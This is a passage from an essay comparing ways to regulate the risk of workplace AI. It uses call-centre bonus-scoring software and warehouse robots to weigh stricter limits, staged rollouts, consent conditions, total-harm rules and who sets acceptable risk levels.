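Jongejan objects to the policy factor itself. He imagines a poor man whose only way to get to work is an old, unsafe car. The formula calls for a strict limit because the man has little choice, but having little choice also makes him more willing to accept the risk. Jongejan would therefore base the factor on opportunity cost, meaning what people would have to give up to avoid the danger. It would depend on the available substitutes, the cost of reducing the risk and the benefits of the activity.

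This makes sense for the car, since the man could lose his job if it were taken off the road. But it works badly when the person who creates the risk also controls the alternatives. The call-centre director could abolish the supervisor's review, point out that her agents now had no substitute for the software, and ask for a looser limit.

A strict limit on new technology can also keep an older, worse method in use. If the regulator capped wrongful losses from software at 0.1% a year but had no rule for human reviewers, the company might have to keep the five-call review, which has a 5% risk.

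### Spending more than the benefit is worth

British regulators leave the limit unchanged and adjust how much an employer has to spend before a precaution's cost counts as grossly disproportionate to its benefit. In guidance on cost-benefit analysis, HSE explains that its nuclear inspectors' rule of thumb started from a cost of up to 3 times the benefit for risks to workers. For risks to the public, they used about 2 times the benefit when the risk was low and 10 times when it was high.

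These factors are rough and date from the 1980s. John Locke, a former head of HSE, suggested them at the inquiry into the Sizewell B nuclear power station, according to *Regulating duties to reduce risks to ALARP* ("as low as reasonably practicable") by ONR, Britain's nuclear regulator. ONR still cited them in October 2025, although the courts have never settled on a number and inspectors judge each case separately.

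Suppose again that preventing one wrongful loss of a bonus is worth £10,000. With a factor of 3, the call centre would have to pay for any measure that cost up to £30,000 per loss prevented. This would include the manager's review of low rankings, at £2,500, but not the second, independent review, at £60,000. Only the factor of 10, for high risks to the public, would require both.

When risks are low, the factor for workers is higher than the factor for the public, even though the public has less choice. HSE's principle is that the factor should grow with the risk, so these numbers don't measure voluntariness. A regulator could make the factor depend on voluntariness by using, say, 3 for compulsory software and 1 for software that agents can decline. A factor of 3 would be close to the 2 and 2.5 in the studies of life-saving programmes that Cross cites, and far below 1,000.

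This approach works even when nobody can measure the remaining risk precisely, because the company only has to estimate what a further precaution would cost and how much harm it would prevent. It also never rules out a system that reduces harm. ONR disregards whether a company can afford a precaution, so a struggling call centre would have to meet the same standard as a rich one.

This approach depends on someone putting a price on the harm, and the company has an interest in a low one. If it valued a wrongful loss at only the £300 bonus that an agent missed, a factor of 3 would require measures costing up to £900, and even the manager's review would be too expensive. ONR guards against this by not letting cost-benefit analysis decide a case alone or override established good practice, but there may be no established practice for new kinds of workplace AI.

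### The same limit with better evidence

A regulator could permit the same error rate for every system but demand more certainty that a system meets it when workers can't refuse exposure. Those workers can't protect themselves by leaving if the vendor's numbers turn out to be wrong.

Greater certainty that a system meets an error limit can require surprisingly little extra testing. If call-scoring software has to show an error rate below 1% by making no mistakes in a random sample, 80% confidence takes 161 calls and 99% confidence takes 459. The larger sample reduces the chance of passing a system with a 1% error rate from one in five to one in 100, with less than three times as much testing. Making the limit ten times stricter at the same confidence level would take about ten times as much.

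However, a test that allows no mistakes often rejects good software too. A system that misjudged only 0.2% of calls, a fifth of the limit, would fail the 459-call test 60% of the time. A larger test of about 1,300 calls that allows up to five mistakes would still give 99% confidence that the error rate is below the limit, and that system would pass it about 95% of the time. At ten minutes a call, a manager would need about 220 hours, or nearly six working weeks, to score them all. She would have to repeat this for any group whose higher error rate the average might hide, such as agents with strong accents.

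Some faults appear only in use, so the regulator could also require a staged rollout, in which a system gets more freedom as the evidence builds up. The call centre's software, for example, puts 40 agents a month in the bottom tenth. For the first two and a half months, a manager could check all 100 low rankings before anyone lost a bonus. Over the next ten months or so, she could check the next 400 after they took effect and repay anyone the software had misjudged. After that she would check only a sample.

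On the earlier figures, 12 of the 480 low rankings a year are wrong. The first 100 would therefore contain two or three errors, with only about an 8% chance of containing none. That is too few to reveal a pattern. By the 500th ranking she would have seen about a dozen errors, around eight of them affecting the 40 agents with strong accents. Those agents make up only a tenth of the staff, so she could hardly miss the pattern.

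The company would also need a rule for when to go back a stage, because moving on after 500 rankings regardless of what the manager finds would only postpone the harm.

The strongest objection to this design is the delay it causes. Half a year without the software would spare the 40 agents about three wrongful losses, but the other 360 would suffer about seven more than with it. Regulators may pay too little attention to losses caused by delay. The Nuclear Regulatory Taskforce's *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025* (2025), a report to the British government, blames some of the high cost and delay in the nuclear sector on a system that "punishes failure but cannot reward success". Officials may have to answer for approving bad software, but they are unlikely to hear complaints if they hold up good software for a year.

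A staged deployment can avoid much of the delay if it starts with the people most likely to benefit. In the warehouse where new robots made the day shift safer and the night shift more dangerous, the company could begin with the day shift and start preventing about eight injuries a year right away. Since even a perfect daytime record wouldn't show how the cameras perform in dim light, the company would have to test them at night, with a dummy in the aisle, before letting the robots work beside the night shift.

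The Taskforce also complains that regulators put process ahead of outcomes, so people excuse poor results when everyone followed the procedure. A staged rollout could easily have the same problem if, for example, a manager approves 100 rankings in an afternoon because the rule requires 100 approvals. A regulator could check for this by secretly including some calls whose correct scores it already knows.

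### Conditions on consent, exit and distribution

A third design leaves the error rate unchanged and addresses the reasons people object to imposed risk. The regulator could let an employer make a system compulsory only if workers' representatives had agreed to it, anyone who wanted a usable alternative could have one, and no group ended up worse off without compensation.

This approach needs no multiplier for voluntariness, and it can produce better results than a limit would. If the 40 agents with strong accents keep the supervisor's review, the call centre's wrongful losses fall by half, to about six a year. The night shift's representatives would presumably ask for the robots to run only by day, which is also the safest arrangement overall.

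Any standard that rewards consent also gives employers a reason to manufacture it. Suppose a regulator allows ten times the risk when workers have chosen a system. The call centre needs both reviews, at £80,000 a year, to meet the strict limit, but neither to meet the looser one. It could instead offer each of its 400 agents £50 to sign a consent form, which would cost £20,000 and save £60,000. The agents would face more errors, and the company could show an inspector the signed forms as evidence of consent.

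The simplest defence is to require consent but never loosen the risk limit because of it. An employer then can't get a looser limit by collecting signatures from workers who had no real choice. But the limit also stays the same when workers freely choose a system, which seems too strict for something like an optional drafting tool.

A regulator that wants to allow more risk when exposure is voluntary should check what happens to people who refuse. It could compare the pay and promotions of agents who declined the software with those of agents who accepted it. It could also count the refusals. If 40 agents could cut their risk from 20% to 5% by opting out, we would expect some to do so. If none do, they probably either don't know their risk or are afraid to refuse. RIVM, the Dutch public health institute, describes a sensible starting point, which is to set the same strict limit for everybody.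 Politicians may then accept a higher risk where meeting the limit would be very expensive, and more readily if the exposure is voluntary. In a workplace, the employer would then have to prove that its staff had a choice.

Jongejan reviews American research showing that compensation often makes people more willing to live near a prison, a power plant or a dump. But an offer of money for hosting nuclear waste can harden opposition, because residents may see it as a bribe. Some night workers might feel the same about an extra $1,050 a year to work beside robots that can't detect them properly, while others would be glad of the money. A regulator could allow payment for lost income but require the company to fix a serious physical danger where it reasonably can.

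The condition that no group may be worse off depends on what counts as a group. Suppose the call centre divides its 400 agents into 20 teams of 20, and every agent has the same 3% risk. At least one team has about a one in three chance of having three or more wrongful losses in a year by luck alone. That is at least 15% of the team, or three times the rate under the old review, although the software treats everyone alike. With enough ways of dividing the staff, someone can always find a group that seems worse off. The company and the representatives should therefore agree before the launch which groups to track, and the vendor should pool results from all its customers.

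Giving representatives a veto has drawbacks too. They could protect 40 agents by blocking software that helps 360, or hold out for a pay rise unrelated to scoring. Any country that adopted this design would need a way to settle deadlocks, such as Germany's conciliation committees.

### Regulating total harm

The last design ignores voluntariness. An employer could use any system that reduced the total harm, whoever suffered the rest of it.

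The night-shift example shows why someone might prefer this to a strict limit. The 1,000 warehouse workers have 20 injuries a year without the robots and 14 with them, three of which the robots cause. If a regulator capped system-caused injuries at one a year per 1,000 workers, the company couldn't use the robots on both shifts. If it also couldn't restrict them to the day shift, the cap would lead to six more injuries a year than no cap.

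The cap would also require someone to decide which injuries the robots had caused. If a picker strains her back while keeping pace with a robot, her employer will blame the lifting rather than the robot, and her lawyer will dispute that. Under a rule on total injuries, the inspector only has to count them.

Jongejan gives a more theoretical reason to disregard voluntariness, though he is clear that his argument assumes only outcomes matter. He considers low voluntariness a symptom of an underlying problem, which in the case of a dangerous factory is that the owner doesn't bear the cost of the risk to the neighbours. People don't choose to be flooded either, but the government's task there is to provide dikes that no household could build alone. Two equally involuntary risks can therefore need different remedies. On this view, the regulator should make the call-centre director pay for the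 errors her software causes, then let her decide how many are worth preventing.

But a rule based on totals would allow the robots even though the night shift's risk rises from 2% to 4.1%, and it would not require the company to justify the increase to those workers or compensate them.

Dutch flood policy applies three tests together instead of choosing one. It limits the risk to each person, limits the chance of accidents that kill many people, and weighs the cost of protection against the damage it would prevent. A dike must be strong enough to meet the strictest of the three. In TU Delft's worked example, the individual limit is strictest in small areas where a flood would kill fewer than about ten people, and the limit on accidents with many deaths is strictest in larger areas.

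A limit on individual risk also misses how total harm grows with the number of people exposed. TU Delft's textbook describes a car whose technical faults give each owner a 1 in 100,000 chance of death a year. If the maker sells 1,000 cars, the faults will cause one death a century. If it sells 10 million, they will cause 100 deaths a year, although each owner's risk is the same. Software spreads even more easily than cars. If 500 call centres like this one bought the same product, it would wrongly cost 6,000 agents a bonus each year, but each director would see only 12 of those cases. Only the vendor, or a regulator that collected its records, could see the total.

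The Dutch limit on large disasters adds three standard deviations to the expected number of deaths, so it penalises harms that come all at once. If each of the 400 agents has a separate 3% chance of losing a bonus, the expected number of losses is 12, and the formula gives about 22. If instead there is a 3% chance each year that a faulty update takes a bonus from all of them, the expected number is still 12, but the formula gives about 217.

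That extra weight is reasonable for deaths, because a disaster can overwhelm hospitals and destroy a whole community. For lost bonuses, scattered losses may deserve the extra weight instead. If all 400 agents lost their bonus in the same month, they would notice immediately and the company would probably pay them back, but nobody finds the 12 scattered losses.

### The designs applied to both workplaces

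The table shows how each design would treat the robots and the scoring software. It assumes a strict limit of one system-caused injury a year per 1,000 workers for the robots and a yearly risk of 0.1% for the bonus.

| Design | Warehouse robots (20 injuries a year without them) | Scoring software (20 wrongful losses a year without it) |
|---|---|---|
| Stricter limit | Day shift only: about 12 injuries | Blocked: 20 losses under the old review |
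| Better evidence, in stages | Day shift first, night shift after tests in dim light | Low rankings affect pay only after a manager's check, until the software has a good record |
| Conditions | Day shift only, or both shifts if night workers agree and receive compensation | Allowed if agents can keep the supervisor: about 6 losses |
| Total harm only | Both shifts allowed: 14 injuries | Allowed for everyone: 12 losses |

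The rule based only on total harm never has the lowest total because it allows any improvement on the old system. A regulator could instead require the lowest total that the employer can reasonably achieve, which would often lead to the same arrangements as the conditions do. The two designs really conflict only when the company can't treat the groups differently, for example because it can't restrict the robots to the day shift. The regulator then has to choose between 14 injuries with unequal risk and 20 with equal risk.

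### Who chooses the number?

All four designs need someone to decide how much harm is too much. In *Acceptable Risk*, Fischhoff calls the acceptable level of risk perhaps the most widely sought quantity in the management of hazardous technologies. It appeals partly because a technology below that level could continue without further worry. But a company that had reached a 1% limit would have no reason to aim for 0.5%. The British duty to keep reducing risk is one way to address this.

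AI companies have rarely stated such a level. In *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, Campos, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) reported that no AI developer had explicitly set a risk tolerance, meaning a level of risk it commits not to exceed. They were writing about developers of the most advanced models and dangers such as cyberattacks, not about employers. They contrast this with aviation, where the US regulator requires that failures likely to bring down an aircraft occur less than once in a billion flight hours. AI developers also tolerate some level of risk, but outsiders can only guess at it from the precautions the companies choose.

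The call-centre director has likewise accepted 12 wrongful losses a year instead of 4 by not spending £20,000 on the manager's review, probably without writing down either number.

Campos and colleagues describe how to turn a stated tolerance into something an inspector can check. The company measures the system's risk and how well its safeguards work, and the tolerance determines how well they must work at each level of risk. Suppose the call centre commits to a yearly risk of at most 1%. The software alone gives the average agent a 3% risk, so the manager's review has to catch two thirds of the errors. For the 40 agents with strong accents, whose risk is 20%, it has to catch 95%. The company would therefore know, before anyone lost a bonus, that a review good enough for the average agent could leave those 40 with a risk of nearly 7%.

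In principle, Campos and colleagues want regulators to set tolerances through a democratic process. Until then, they think developers should state their own, consult the public and justify any large departure from the norms in other industries. Khlaaf and West (2025) are more worried about the companies' role. In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, which is mainly about military AI, they argue that because governments haven't agreed on acceptable risks, the industry has taken over a decision that belongs to the public. In support, they cite Starr's view that a technologist in a democracy should supply the numbers and leave the decision to others.

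Khlaaf and West also reject average human performance as a safety threshold for defence systems, because AI fails in different and less predictable ways than people do. The same concern applies in a call centre, where the software's mistakes fall on the same agents every month while a supervisor's are scattered. But a regulator can hardly ignore human performance when the alternative to the software is a supervisor with a 5% error rate. To address both points, it could compare the software with the supervisor separately for each group of agents.

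Someone has to decide what to count before choosing a number. The Health Council of the Netherlands' *Risk is more than just a number* (1996) recommends that risk assessors not make this choice alone, and that the official responsible for the decision represent the preferences of the people involved. A vendor deciding alone might report the percentage of calls its software scores correctly, since that is easy to measure and sounds impressive. The agents would more likely ask how many of them will wrongly lose a bonus, how many of those have strong accents, and how long it takes to get the money back.
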